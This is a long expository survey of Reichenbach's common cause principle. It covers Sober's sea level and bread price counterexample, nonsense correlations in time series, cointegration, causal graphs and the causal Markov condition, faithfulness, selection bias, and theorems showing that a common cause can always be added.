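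The sea level in Venice and the price of bread in Britain have both risen over the past few centuries. Sober supposes that the causes of each rise are entirely separate. San Pedro, in *Venetian Sea Levels, British Bread Prices and the Principle of the Common Cause*, reprints the figures Sober used to illustrate the case:

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
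| Sea level | 22 | 23 | 24 | 25 | 28 | 29 | 30 | 31 | 26.5 |
| Bread price | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 14 | 15 | 19 | 20 | 11.625 |

Sea levels and bread prices are each above average in half of the years. If the two were independent, both would be above average in a quarter of the years, but both are above average in half. So if we treat these frequencies as probabilities, high sea levels and high bread prices are correlated, although neither causes the other and they have no common cause.

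Sober argues that a longer record would show the same pattern, so the correlation is not due to an unrepresentative sample, and San Pedro agrees. A hidden common cause, such as industrial growth affecting both the climate and the price of food, could conceivably explain the actual history of Venice and Britain. But any two quantities that keep rising will produce such a table, and it is hard to believe that every such pair has a common cause. Sober thinks each quantity rises for "endogenous reasons", that is, reasons of its own.

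### Yule's nonsense correlations

Statisticians had known of such cases for decades. In 1925 Udny Yule told the Royal Statistical Society that in England, from 1866 to 1911, the death rate and the proportion of marriages that took place in the Church of England had a correlation coefficient of 0.95. This coefficient measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, and runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no linear relation. For Sober's table it is 0.99. Yule's correlation would have counted as highly significant by the usual test, but nobody thought that church weddings caused deaths.

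Yule asked which assumption of the test had failed. The test assumes that each year's pair of numbers is drawn at random, independently of the other years, but in real data each year tends to resemble the one before. To find out how much this mattered, Yule simulated pairs of unrelated series of ten terms each. When every term was a fresh random number, the correlation coefficients clustered around 0. When each series was a random walk, in which every term is the previous one plus a random step, the coefficients spread much more widely. When he added up the terms of random walks to make still smoother series, coefficients near −1 and 1 became the most common.

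A random walk that has climbed well above its average usually stays there for a long time, because it can only return step by step. Two unrelated walks therefore often drift in the same direction, or in opposite directions, for much of the record. A longer record doesn't help, because it gives the walks time to drift further. In 1986 the econometrician Peter Phillips worked out what happens as the record grows without limit. Johansen (2007), in *Correlation, regression, and cointegration of nonstationary economic time series*, explains that the correlation coefficient for two independent random walks doesn't approach a fixed value and can fall anywhere between −1 and 1. If the series instead have steady trends, like those in Sober's example, the coefficient approaches 1 when the trends go the same way and −1 when they go opposite ways, even if the fluctuations around the trends are independent.

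Two quantities with a nonsense correlation may still be causally related. Johansen mentions a published correlation coefficient of 0.88 between global temperature and the rate of sea level rise. Warming does raise the sea level, but we know that from physics. Johansen argues that it is not obvious how to interpret the 0.88, because both series have trends.

### Is it a correlation at all?

In 2003 the economist Kevin Hoover and the philosopher Daniel Steel both replied to Sober. Hoover distinguishes an association, which is a feature of a sample, from a correlation, which is a feature of the probabilities that produced the sample. Reichenbach's principle is about correlations. We can estimate the proportion of black balls in an urn by drawing balls and counting the black ones, because every draw is made from the same urn and no draw affects the next. Sober's series are nonstationary, which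 means that the probabilities themselves change over time, so his eight years are not like eight draws from one urn.

Suppose that the sea level and the price of bread each follow their own rising trend plus a random yearly fluctuation, and that the two fluctuations are independent. By year 8, the sea level is practically certain to be above 26.5 and the price of bread above 11.625. The probability of both is also practically 1, which equals the product of the separate probabilities, as independence requires. In year 1 all three probabilities are close to 0, and again there is no correlation. High sea levels and expensive bread are therefore independent in every year, and the association appears only when we pool years that have different probabilities. Hoover concludes that the example does not violate the principle.

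San Pedro reports that Steel thinks pooling can produce a real correlation. Suppose that in an early period the sea is high in 10% of years and bread is expensive in 10%, independently, and that in a late period of equal length both figures are 90%. Over the two periods together, each is high half the time. Both are high in 1% of the early years and 81% of the late ones, or 41% overall, compared with the 25% that independence would give. By what statisticians call the mixing theorem, if two variables are independent within each of two groups, they stay independent after mixing only if at least one of them has the same probabilities in both groups. Steel accepts that the principle should not be applied to nonstationary series, but he still counts Sober's case as a genuine counterexample to it.

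San Pedro agrees with Steel that sea levels and bread prices are correlated, but not that they are a counterexample to Reichenbach's principle. He points out that the date screens off the sea level from the price of bread. In years 5 to 8, both are always above average, so each has probability 1 and so does the pair. But he admits he can't see how a date could be a cause, and he prefers to call the correlation "purely formal". Reichenbach wanted causes for improbable coincidences, and it isn't improbable for two rising quantities to be high at the same time.

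How to answer the example depends on what the probabilities describe. Suppose somebody writes each year's two figures on a card, shuffles the cards and draws one. The two figures they read are then truly correlated, but the draw, in which the sea and the bakers played no part, is an ordinary common cause of both readings and screens them off from each other. If the probabilities instead describe what the sea and the price of bread will do in a given year, there is no correlation to explain. The principle survives in both cases, though a critic can object that years are not drawn at random and that "half of the years" is a legitimate frequency without a draw.

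This defence doesn't cover the pairs of lamps that have flashed in step for ever, because the frequencies there come from observing many pairs at one moment, not from pooling observations of one pair at different times. A real-world counterexample of that kind would be much more serious than Sober's.

Arntzenius suggests another reply. This year's sea level and bread price are plausibly independent of each other given last year's sea level and bread price. An earlier state therefore screens off the correlation, which is all his own statement of the principle requires. But this state combines one cause of the sea level with a different cause of the price. Few people would call that combination a common cause, and if the principle allowed it, an investigator could no longer use the principle to infer that the two quantities share anything.

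Sober also considered retreating to a weaker principle that avoids the counterexample of bread prices and sea levels. He rejected it by distinguishing two kinds of resemblance between species. Robins and sparrows inherited their wings from a common ancestor, so their wings are homologous. Birds and bats evolved wings separately, which biologists call homoplasy. Their resemblance has separate causes, yet it is not merely a shared trend over time. A defender of Reichenbach could answer that flight is useful to both and that similar pressures acted on both lineages, but two similar pressures are not one cause.

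### Taking differences

To test whether two series are causally linked, investigators need a way around the trends, and the simplest is to compare changes instead of levels. In Sober's table the sea rises by 1, 1, 1, 3, 1, 1 and 1, and the price of bread by 1, 1, 4, 4, 1, 4 and 1. The correlation coefficient is 0.47 for the changes, compared with 0.99 for the levels. Even the 0.47 comes entirely from the step between years 4 and 5, since the sea rises by the same amount in all the other steps. Three of the seven rises in the price of bread are large, so the sea's only large rise would coincide with one of them by chance three times in seven.

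Differencing turns a random walk into a series of independent steps, and a straight trend into a constant. The result is stationary, which means it has about the same mean in every part of the record (Hoover, Juselius and Johansen, 2023, *A Graphical Causal-Search Methodology for Cointegrated Systems*). But differencing once is not always enough, because if a series rises faster and faster, its changes also have a trend. The smoothest series in Yule's simulations become random walks when differenced once, so their changes can produce new nonsense correlations.

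Differencing can also hide a real connection. Johansen analysed interest rates in Australia and the United States from 1972 to 1991. Each wandered like a random walk, but the gap between them kept returning to about 3 percentage points. Economists call such series cointegrated. Each quarter, the Australian rate moved to close about 17% of any departure from the usual gap, while the American rate showed no clear response. If the gap grew to 5 points, this effect would lower the Australian rate by about a third of a point in the next quarter. Johansen concludes that the American rate was driving the Australian one. Somebody who compared only the two rates' changes in the same quarter could miss this, because the response depends on the levels. The ordinary coefficient for the levels, 0.60, doesn't show it either.

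Cointegration seems closer to what Reichenbach was looking for, because nothing makes independent random walks keep returning to a fixed gap. If two random walks do, either one follows the other or both follow something else. But the test does not suit series with fixed trends. If the sea rises by 1 unit a year and the price of bread by 2, then the price of bread minus twice the sea level has no trend, even if the two are unrelated. So economists must work out whether the series follow fixed trends or random walks before they can count a stable combination as evidence of a causal link. Hoover and colleagues use cointegrated data to search for causal graphs in macroeconomics. Econometricians are still discussing the subject, and Ericsson and Martinez (2026), in *Unit Roots and Cointegration*, published a panel discussion with Phillips, Johansen, Katarina Juselius and David Hendry.

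### Illnesses that last for days

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a worry about replies like Hoover's. If the principle does not apply to time series, it may also fail to apply to the standard examples that are supposed to support it. In the theatre troupe example, an actor who is ill tonight is likely to be ill tomorrow, and after recovering may be immune for a while, so the troupe's nights are not independent draws.

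The reply can be narrower than that, because a record can have persistence without a trend. The observer then needs more nights, since each night resembles the last. But if illness comes and goes at a steady rate over the years, the observed frequencies will still eventually approach the underlying probabilities, as Johansen points out for stationary series in general.

A standard approximation tells us how many more. Suppose that the coefficient between one night and the next is r for both actors, and that it fades steadily over longer intervals. Then n nights carry about as much information about the correlation between the actors as

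n(1 − r²)/(1 + r²)

independent nights. With r = 0.8, a hundred nights are worth about 22. The illnesses of the leading man and the leading lady have a coefficient of about 0.31, which would take some 41 independent nights to distinguish from chance, or about 187 nights of the troupe's actual record. That is still practicable. With r = 0.99, however, a hundred nights are worth only one. As r approaches 1 the series becomes a random walk, and no number of nights is enough.

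Excluding nonstationary series therefore leaves the troupe within the principle's scope, at least in theory. In practice the boundary is hard to find, because over a short record a very persistent stationary series looks just like a random walk. Seasons make it harder still. If both actors are ill more often in winter, the date partly screens off their illnesses, just as it does for bread prices and sea levels. But winter exposes both actors to the same viruses and cold theatres, so their correlation isn't purely formal. The date stands in for shared causes of the illnesses, but for separate causes of the changes in bread prices and sea levels. An investigator needs more than the probabilities to tell the two cases apart.

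### A rule with exceptions

Reiss (2007), in *Time series, nonsense correlations and the principle of the common cause*, finds problems both with attempts to defuse Sober's example and with attempts to show that it has no practical consequences. One difficulty for Hoover's defence is that researchers begin with samples. If the principle applies only to correlations in the underlying probabilities, they can't use it until they have a good model of how the data arose, and by then they have done much of the work. Reiss therefore restates the principle as an openly fallible rule about evidence. Under such a rule, an association gives some reason to suspect a causal link, but that reason disappears if a shared trend or a biased sample explains the association equally well.

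Sober similarly distinguishes what exists from what we have reason to believe. He thinks that the truth in Reichenbach's principle concerns what we have reason to believe, and that likelihoods express it best. Two rising series are like two species with the same adaptive trait. If we already know that each series is rising, high values will coincide whether or not the series share a cause, so the coincidence is almost no evidence of a common cause. If both suddenly fell in the same year, against their trends, the match would be like a rare and useless trait shared by two species, and separate causes would make it much less probable than a common cause would.

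Reiss's rule can start from a bare association, but it does not measure how much evidence the association provides. The likelihood comparison does, provided somebody can supply the probabilities, and Forster's objection applies to that condition. As with Reichenbach's cube, however, the comparison leaves out how plausible each hypothesis was beforehand. A hidden cause that forced the sea and the price of bread to take exactly the values in Sober's table would make those values certain, so no rival hypothesis could have a higher likelihood. Sober dismisses a common cause here because it is implausible "given the rest of what we believe", and that judgement does not come from the likelihoods.

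## Causal graphs turn the principle into a modelling assumption, 1984 to 2025

To dismiss a common cause of sea levels and bread prices, Sober had to appeal to beliefs outside his formulas. Researchers who build causal models write such beliefs down as arrows in a graph, and then need a rule for working out which correlations the arrows allow. The statisticians Kiiveri, Speed and Carlin proposed a version of this rule, the causal Markov condition, in 1984. Judea Pearl then built a detailed theory of causal inference on it, as did Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines at Carnegie Mellon University.

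### The causal Markov condition

According to the condition, each variable in a causal graph is independent of its non-effects once we fix its direct causes. If PA(X) stands for the direct causes of X, and Y for any variables that X does not influence, then

P(X | PA(X), Y) = P(X | PA(X)).

Suppose we add two variables to the weather log: power cuts, and whether a road crew is digging near the cable. Storms and digging both sometimes cause power cuts. The graph has arrows from pressure to the barometer and to storms, and from storms and digging to power cuts. If we know whether a storm came and whether the crew was digging, the pressure and the barometer provide no further information about power cuts. Scheines, in *An Introduction to Causal Inference*, compares this to a process whose future depends on its present state but not on how it got there. Digging has no cause in the graph, so it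 must be independent of pressure, storms and the barometer even when we hold no variables fixed.

An equivalent form of the condition gives the probability of any complete set of values as a product, with one factor for each variable:

P(X₁, ..., Xₙ) = P(X₁ | PA(X₁)) × ... × P(Xₙ | PA(Xₙ)).

To derive this, we list the variables with causes before effects. By the laws of probability, we can write the joint probability as a product with one factor for each variable, conditional on all the earlier variables. By the screening form of the condition, we can then drop from each factor the earlier variables that aren't direct causes.

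Suppose the crew digs on 10% of days, and the power fails on half the days with only a storm or only digging, on three quarters of the days with both, and on no other days. The probability of a day with low pressure, a falling barometer, a storm, no digging and a power cut is then 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.0405. With the graph, we need ten numbers instead of 31 to work out the probability of every combination of the five yes-or-no variables.

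### Following the paths

Pearl's criterion of d-separation is a way of reading independence off a graph. A path is a chain of arrows that joins two variables, whichever way the arrows point. A set of variables Z blocks a path if

- some variable on the path belongs to Z and is not a collider on that path, or
- the path contains a collider, and neither the collider nor any of its effects belongs to Z.

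If Z blocks every path between X and Y, it d-separates them, and the causal Markov condition implies that X and Y are independent conditional on Z.

The only path between the barometer and the digging is

barometer ← pressure → storm → power cut ← digging.

The power cut is a collider, so if we fix nothing, the path is blocked and the barometer and the digging are independent. Looking only at days with a power cut opens the path. The probability that the crew was digging on those days is 0.40, but it drops to 0.24 if the barometer also fell, because a storm probably came and would explain the power cut. Fixing the storm as well blocks the path again. On stormy days with a power cut, the probability of digging is 0.14 whether or not the barometer fell. Looking only at days when the electric clocks stopped would also open the path, because stopped clocks are an effect of power cuts.

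*On the Logic of Causal Models* proves that d-separation is complete, meaning that it identifies every independence that a graph guarantees. For any variables that the criterion leaves connected, the proof constructs a probability distribution that obeys the graph and in which those variables are dependent.

### Recovering Reichenbach's principle

The common cause principle follows from the causal Markov condition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. If X and Y are correlated and neither causes the other, at least one path between them has no collider (a variable where two arrows on the path meet), because they would otherwise be independent. Along that path from X to Y, once one arrow points towards Y, all the later ones must too, or two arrows would meet. The arrows can't all point towards Y or all point towards X, since neither variable causes the other. The path must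 therefore run against the arrows from X back to some third variable and then with the arrows to Y, which makes that variable a common cause of X and Y.

The set Z of all common causes of X and Y in the graph also screens off X from Y. Each path between them without a collider has a common cause at its top, which blocks it. A path with a collider is blocked unless the collider or one of its effects is in Z. In that case, the collider's neighbour on the path also causes both X and Y, so it is in Z too. This neighbour can't be X or Y, since nothing in the graph causes itself, and it isn't a collider, so it blocks the path.

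### Independent error terms

Why should anyone accept the condition? Pearl and Verma (1991), in *A Theory of Inferred Causation*, supplied a theorem that seems to answer this. Suppose each variable is a function of its direct causes and an error term, which stands for every other influence on it:

Xᵢ = fᵢ(PA(Xᵢ), Uᵢ).

If the graph has no cycles and the error terms are independent of one another, the causal Markov condition holds, whatever the form of the functions. This is because once we fix the direct causes of X, only its own error term can change it. That term is independent of the other error terms, which determine everything X does not influence. Scheines reports that Kiiveri and Speed published a result of this kind for linear equations in 1982.

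The theorem extends Allen and colleagues' argument from a single common cause to whole graphs and relies on the same assumption. Modellers usually expect error terms to be independent when the set of variables is causally sufficient, meaning that it omits no common cause of its members. The error terms are then causally unconnected, since any connection between two of them would give their variables an omitted common cause. But to conclude that the error terms are independent, we also need the qualitative part of Reichenbach's principle, that causally unconnected things are uncorrelated.

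The theorem does not prove the principle, because it assumes that causally unconnected error terms are independent. Spirtes, in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, calls this premise the weak causal Markov assumption and notes that it entails the full causal Markov condition if the equations are deterministic. But somebody who believes that two lamps could have flashed in step for ever without a common cause will also reject the premise.

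Some writers make independence part of the definition of a model. *Identifying Independencies in Causal Graphs with Feedback* calls a causal theory "Markovian" only if its error terms are independent and its graph has no cycles. This avoids the circularity, but the theorem can't show whether any real system fits the definition.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two attitudes to that question. Pearl thinks that large-scale systems are deterministic, although nobody can measure everything that affects them. On his view, a modeller should include enough variables for the remaining influences to be independent, which makes the model a useful approximation. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines treat the condition as an empirical assumption about well-chosen large-scale variables. They argue that a great many systems satisfy it and that randomised trials already rely on it. Suppose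 a coin toss decides which patients get a drug, and those who get it recover more often. Researchers conclude that the drug helps because they assume that treatment and recovery would be uncorrelated if it had no effect.

This is a good argument against rejecting the condition altogether. But a trial relies on the condition only for coin tosses, and a critic can accept it there while doubting that the unmeasured influences on two economic series are independent.

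The requirement that variables be well chosen also excludes many failures. Suppose the amounts a household spends on rent, food and travel are independent. Rent plus food is still correlated with food plus travel, but only because both totals include food. Variables can also be too coarse. Suppose that half of the 200 low-pressure days in the weather log had very low pressure. The barometer fell on all 100 of these days and storms came on 80. On the other 100, the barometer fell on 80 and storms came on 20. There are still 180 falls and 100 storms in total, but they now coincide on 96 days instead of 90. "Low pressure" no longer screens them off, because a falling barometer is evidence that the pressure was very low.

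### Variables without causes

Every finite graph without cycles contains at least one variable with no cause in the graph, so modellers who accept the general causal principle treat exogenous variables and error terms as stand-ins for causes they have left out. According to *A Definition and Graphical Representation for Causality*, Pearl's models assign causes only to variables with an arrow pointing at them. The other variables may or may not have causes, and need only be independent of one another.

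The omitted causes do not have to exist for the mathematics to work. For example, we can write a deterministic equation for the storms in the weather log. Let U be a random number between 0 and 1, and let a storm come if U is below 0.5 on a low-pressure day or below 0.1 on any other day. The equation and the probabilities are the same whether U summarises the moisture in the air and everything else that matters or represents pure chance. We could do this for any variable, much as Russell could find a function for any motion, so the success of a causal model is no evidence that everything has a cause. Pure chance makes a difference only when one chance event affects two variables, as in Cartwright's factory. Their error terms are then correlated even though the modeller has omitted no common cause.

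In models that develop over time, each variable depends on earlier values of the variables, so Spirtes stipulates initial values to stop the regress of causes. He sees no reason to assume that these are independent, since the same equations may have produced them from still earlier values with a common cause. One solution is to wait until the initial values no longer matter. Suppose each of two quantities keeps nine tenths of its previous value at every step and adds independent noise. Their initial covariance, a measure of how far they vary together, is multiplied by 0.81 at each step, so only 1.5% of it is left after 20 steps. Waiting would not work for the lamps, which have no noise and so keep their initial correlation for ever.

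The other solution is to join the initial values with a double-headed arrow, which stands for an unnamed common cause from before the model begins. A modeller who does this whenever initial values are correlated assumes the common cause principle, so no initial correlation could count against it.

### Common causes, but not all causes

Scheines illustrates the choice of variables with a graph in which smoking causes both yellowed fingers and lung cancer:

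fingers = β₁ × smoking + ε₁
cancer = β₂ × smoking + ε₂

Here β₁ and β₂ measure the strength of the effects, and ε₁ and ε₂ are error terms. The graph leaves out asbestos, which also causes lung cancer. This is harmless because asbestos affects only ε₂, so the error terms remain independent. The graph also leaves out the damage to the lining of the lungs through which smoking causes cancer. A more detailed graph would show that smoking acts indirectly, but smoking would still be a cause.

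A gene that both led people to smoke and gave them cancer would affect the error terms for smoking and cancer, so the two terms would no longer be independent. A researcher who left out the gene would attribute some of its effect to smoking.

Even a graph that includes every common cause may contain variables that nobody can measure. In another of Scheines's examples, intelligence affects four test scores and screens them off from one another. The graph satisfies the causal Markov condition, but the four scores alone are not causally sufficient, and no two of them are independent.

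Scheines admits that causal sufficiency "rarely seems reasonable". According to *Challenges in Statistics* (2025), most work on causal inference since the 1980s has nevertheless assumed that researchers observe every confounder, meaning a common cause that could mislead them. Papineau reports that epidemiologists and social scientists often think they can deal with the problem by choosing their variables carefully, while enthusiasts for evidence-based medicine trust only randomised trials. Econometricians tend to fall between the two.

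### Anxiety, weight and blood pressure

Papineau uses anxiety, weight and high blood pressure to show how researchers infer causes from correlations, and how an omitted common cause can mislead them. In the example, half of a large population is anxious, half is overweight, and the two traits are independent. The table gives the share of each group with high blood pressure.

| | Overweight | Not overweight |
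|---|---|---|
| Anxious | 70% | 40% |
| Calm | 50% | 20% |

Blood pressure is correlated with both anxiety and weight, so by the common cause principle it is causally linked to each. If blood pressure caused either of them, the path between anxiety and weight through blood pressure would have no collider, and we would expect anxiety and weight to be correlated. They are not, so both arrows must point to blood pressure. If the three variables are causally sufficient, anxiety and excess weight both cause high blood pressure. Anxiety raises its probability by 20 percentage points.

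Now suppose that anxiety has no effect on blood pressure, but social class affects both. Half of overweight people are poor, and so are half of everyone else. Three quarters of the poor are anxious, compared with a quarter of the better-off. Among the poor, 80% of those who are overweight and 50% of the rest have high blood pressure. Among the better-off, the figures are 40% and 10%.

These assumptions produce the same table. For example, three quarters of anxious people are poor, so the share of anxious, overweight people who have high blood pressure is 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 40% = 70%. Surveying more people about the same three variables would not distinguish the two cases, but relieving somebody's anxiety would lower their risk of high blood pressure by 20 points in the first case and not at all in the second. If the researchers also recorded social class, they would find that it screens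 off anxiety from blood pressure.

Part of the inference survives. In the second case the path is

anxiety ← class → blood pressure ← weight,

and blood pressure is still a collider. Scheines points out that a variable in this position is not a cause of the other two in any graph that fits the data, even if we allow for hidden common causes.

With a fourth variable, researchers can sometimes show that one thing does cause another. Suppose that blood pressure screens off strokes from both anxiety and weight. If a hidden factor caused both high blood pressure and strokes, blood pressure would be a collider on the path from weight to strokes. Weight and strokes would then be correlated among people with the same blood pressure. The same would happen if strokes caused high blood pressure. Since no such correlation appears, high blood pressure causes strokes.

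*Challenges in Statistics* also describes a method that uses an instrument, a variable that is independent of the hidden causes. Suppose a coin toss decides who is offered a free course that reduces anxiety. Social class may affect both anxiety and blood pressure, but it doesn't affect the coin. If the offer affects blood pressure only through anxiety, any change in blood pressure must come from the change in anxiety. An offer that makes 20% of people calm would reduce high blood pressure by 0.2 × 20 = 4 percentage points in the first case, and leave it unchanged in the second. Researchers don't have to identify every common cause of anxiety and blood pressure, but they must still assume that the coin is independent of the patients' circumstances.

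### When causes cancel out

The causal Markov condition never implies that two variables are correlated. To infer that blood pressure was a collider, we also had to assume that a causal connection between anxiety and weight would produce a correlation. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines call this assumption faithfulness. It holds when the only independencies among the variables are those that the graph guarantees. With faithfulness, we can infer the absence of a causal link from the absence of a correlation, in addition to inferring a link from a correlation by the common cause principle.

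Germund Hesslow published the standard counterexample in 1976. Birth control pills can cause thrombosis (blood clots), but they also prevent pregnancy, which itself causes thrombosis. Suppose that 10 in 10,000 women who are neither pregnant nor on the pill get thrombosis, compared with 30 in 10,000 pregnant women and 20 in 10,000 women on the pill. Suppose also that half of the women who don't take the pill become pregnant, and none of those who do. Thrombosis then affects 20 in 10,000 women in each group, so the pill is uncorrelated with thrombosis even though it affects thrombosis in two ways.

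A researcher who assumed faithfulness and causal sufficiency would wrongly conclude from these figures that thrombosis causes pregnancy. The pill and thrombosis are independent, and each is correlated with pregnancy, which is the same pattern as anxiety, weight and blood pressure.

Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines proved that in linear models such exact cancellation has measure zero, so picking the strengths of the effects at random would practically never produce it. Scheines argues that scientists in every field prefer to explain a regularity by the structure of a system rather than by luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls faithfulness a methodological principle for the same reason. Under this principle, we should prefer a graph that guarantees an observed independence to one that merely allows it.

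The argument from measure zero assumes that nothing adjusts the effects to one another, but a good thermostat does. Cold weather lowers the temperature of a house and makes the thermostat turn up the heating, so the indoor temperature may be almost uncorrelated with the weather. Papineau adds that researchers work with limited samples, in which they can easily mistake effects that nearly cancel for effects that cancel exactly. If 21 rather than 20 in 10,000 women on the pill got a thrombosis, a study would need about three million women in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

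Faithfulness can also conflict with what researchers believe about hidden causes. In an example Scheines discusses, three variables occur in a known order, and the second screens off the first from the third. Given faithfulness, the second must cause the third, and the two can have no hidden common cause. The epidemiologist James Robins thought that there are always hidden common causes in epidemiology, and would rather have given up faithfulness than accept this conclusion.

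Cancellation does not threaten the common cause principle, which applies only where there is a correlation. Selection does threaten it.

### Selecting on a collider

Suppose a clinic draws its patients from the population in the table and treats only people with high blood pressure. Anxiety and weight are correlated among these patients although they have no causal link, as in Papineau's original version of the example. Of the anxious patients, 64% are overweight, compared with 71% of the calm ones, and treating more patients would not remove the difference.

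By the rules of d-separation, choosing people by a common effect of two variables opens the path between those variables. Papineau therefore suggests stating the principle more carefully: if two variables are still correlated once we fix Z, then Z does not d-separate them. The clinic has fixed blood pressure, so this version allows the correlation between anxiety and weight. But to apply it, researchers have to know how people came to be in their data, which they can't learn from the correlation alone.

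The problem can arise wherever researchers use the simpler principle. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) applies it to programs that estimate people's ages from molecular measurements. The paper argues that molecules can't plausibly affect how much time has passed since somebody's birth, so either age affects the molecules or common biological causes produce both the molecular patterns and the visible signs of ageing. This is convincing for most of the measurements, but studies of living people include only those who have survived. If a gene variant protects people against early death, it will be more common among 95-year-olds than among 30-year-olds, even though age doesn't cause the variant and the two have no common cause.

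### Time series and machine learning

Causal discovery now has a large literature of its own. *One Thing Leads to Another*, a tutorial on time series by Butler, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), describes a fragmented field with applications in agriculture, Earth science and healthcare. Some of this work still draws directly on Reichenbach.

*Re-examining Granger Causality with Causal Bayesian Networks and Reichenbach's Principles* (Adedayo 2025) starts from a test that the economist Clive Granger proposed in 1969. One series "Granger-causes" another if its past improves predictions of the other beyond what the other's own past provides. This can happen just because both series have a common cause. Adedayo accepts a causal link only if a pair passes two tests, which correspond roughly to Reichenbach's correlation and screening conditions. The two series must be correlated on their own, which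 rules out two independent causes of a common effect. They must also still be correlated once we fix the histories of all the other variables, which rules out two effects of a measured common cause.

Adedayo's argument that only true causal links pass both tests assumes causal sufficiency. If the common cause is hidden, nobody can fix its history, and its effects may pass both tests. The first test, which requires a correlation, also excludes some real causes, and Hesslow's pill would fail it.

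Khalafyan, Allahverdyan and Hovhannisyan (2025), in *Nonnegative matrix factorization and the principle of the common cause*, use the mathematics of screening off to simplify collections of images. Nonnegative matrix factorisation approximates every image in a collection as a mixture of a small number of basis images. If we rescale the brightness of all the pixels to add up to 1, we can treat it as a joint probability of pixels and images. The basis images, b, then take the place of the common cause:

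p(pixel, image) ≈ the sum over b of p(pixel | b) × p(b, image).

Users of the method must choose how many basis images to allow. If screening off held exactly, p(pixel | image) would be a weighted average of the values of p(pixel | b), so it would lie between the smallest and largest of them. Khalafyan and colleagues add basis images until this is true of every pixel in every image. They need 14 for a set of 256 simple drawings, 26 for 400 photographs of faces and 30 for a larger collection of faces. They also group images with the same "common cause". But a basis image is a product of the calculation, and nobody supposes that it caused the photographs. The method needs only the criterion of screening off, which San Pedro and Suárez distinguished from the claim that common causes exist.

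Even when a hidden common cause exists, the probabilities of its two effects don't determine exactly what it is like. In *The most likely common cause*, Hovhannisyan and Allahverdyan (2023) return to Reichenbach's geysers and suppose that both spout with probability 0.10, each spouts alone with probability 0.01, and neither spouts with probability 0.88. These figures fit a cause that is present about 10% of the time and always sets off both geysers, if each also spouts about 1% of the time without it. They fit equally well a cause that is present about 12% of the time and sets off each geyser with probability 0.91, if neither ever spouts without it. Hovhannisyan and Allahverdyan choose among the possibilities by a generalised form of maximum likelihood, which selects a cause that is present about 11% of the time and sets off each geyser with probability 0.94. This method is reasonable when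 there is no other information, but the correlation alone would not show that the choice was right.

Other researchers doubt that machine learning should look for causes behind every dependence. In *Causality in the human niche*, Lange and Kording (2025) argue, contrary to Reichenbach, that "not all relations are usefully modeled as causal relations". For instance, the relation between a bicycle and its wheels is between a concept and a property, not a cause and an effect. Reichenbach's principle is about distinct things, so it does not apply to this example, but it does apply to the correlation between photographs and their labels. Lange and Kording report that machine learning researchers disagree about whether categories cause data or data cause categories. The answer may vary between collections, because the category influences the picture if a photographer sets out to photograph bicycles,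 but the picture influences the label if somebody labels it afterwards.

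## Can the principle be refuted? Theorems on hidden common causes from 1999

When no variable in a causal model accounts for a correlation, the modeller can always suppose that a hidden common cause does. Hofer-Szabó, Rédei and Szabó proved in *On Reichenbach's common cause principle and Reichenbach's notion of common cause* (1999) that the correlation itself can never rule this out. Whatever its size, one can consistently add an event that meets Reichenbach's four conditions. A critic therefore can't refute the principle just by producing a correlation with no known common cause.

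### Adding an event

A probability space consists of a set of possible outcomes, a collection of events (sets of those outcomes), and a probability for each event. A simple space for the theatre troupe has four outcomes: both actors are ill (0.073), only she is (0.097), only he is (0.097), or neither is (0.733). Her illness, A, is the event containing the first two outcomes, so its probability is 0.17. His illness, B, has the same probability. Of the 16 events in this space, only A and B themselves meet the four conditions. They do so trivially, since once we know whether she is ill, learning about him can't change the probability that she is. Hofer-Szabó and colleagues don't count such cases as common causes.

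This space leaves out the food. To include it, we need to embed the space in a larger one. Every event in the small space corresponds to an event in the larger one, with the same probability and the same logical relations to the others. The larger space only adds finer distinctions, such as whether the food was tainted on a night when both actors were ill.

Hofer-Szabó and colleagues make two copies of the original space, one for nights with C and one for nights without it, and divide the probability of each outcome between them. To find the right shares, they first choose p(A | C) and p(B | C). If d stands for the excess p(AB) − p(A)p(B), then

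p(C) = d / (d + [p(A | C) − p(A)] × [p(B | C) − p(B)]),

and the remaining probabilities follow. The table shows the result when both chosen probabilities are 0.8 and when both are 1.

| | Total | With C (0.8) | Without C (0.8) | With C (1) | Without C (1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both ill | 0.073 | 0.064 | 0.009 | 0.060 | 0.013 |
| Only she is ill | 0.097 | 0.016 | 0.081 | 0 | 0.097 |
| Only he is ill | 0.097 | 0.016 | 0.081 | 0 | 0.097 |
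| Neither ill | 0.733 | 0.004 | 0.729 | 0 | 0.733 |
| All nights | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.060 | 0.940 |

Setting both probabilities to 0.8 gives the tainted food of the original example, which is present on 10% of nights. Setting both to 1 gives a cause that is present on only about 6% of nights but always makes both actors ill. Without it, each falls ill with probability 0.117. Both versions reproduce the troupe's record exactly, as does any choice of the two probabilities between 0.43 and 1, and p(C) can be anything from 0.06 to 0.40. As with the geysers, the correlation doesn't determine what its common cause is like.

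### The clerk's stamp

Nothing in this construction makes C a cause. Suppose that at the end of the season a clerk goes through the troupe's records and stamps, at random, 82% of the nights on which both actors were ill. The stamp then has the probabilities in the last two columns. Both actors were ill on every stamped night, and their illnesses are independent on the rest. The clerk could also match the probabilities for the tainted food by stamping 88% of the nights on which both were ill, 16% of those on which one was, and 0.5% of the others. Either way, the stamp meets all four conditions but made nobody ill, like the inspector's test of the troupe's food. The proof divides up the outcomes in the same way, so it guarantees only that some event meets the conditions.

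If a common cause may have more than two values, even the clerk is unnecessary, because the variable that records which of the four outcomes occurred screens off A from B. On nights when only she is ill, for example, A has probability 1, B has probability 0, and both occur with probability 0, which is 1 × 0. The probabilities also multiply this way for the other three outcomes. Every pair of events has a variable like this in its own probability space.

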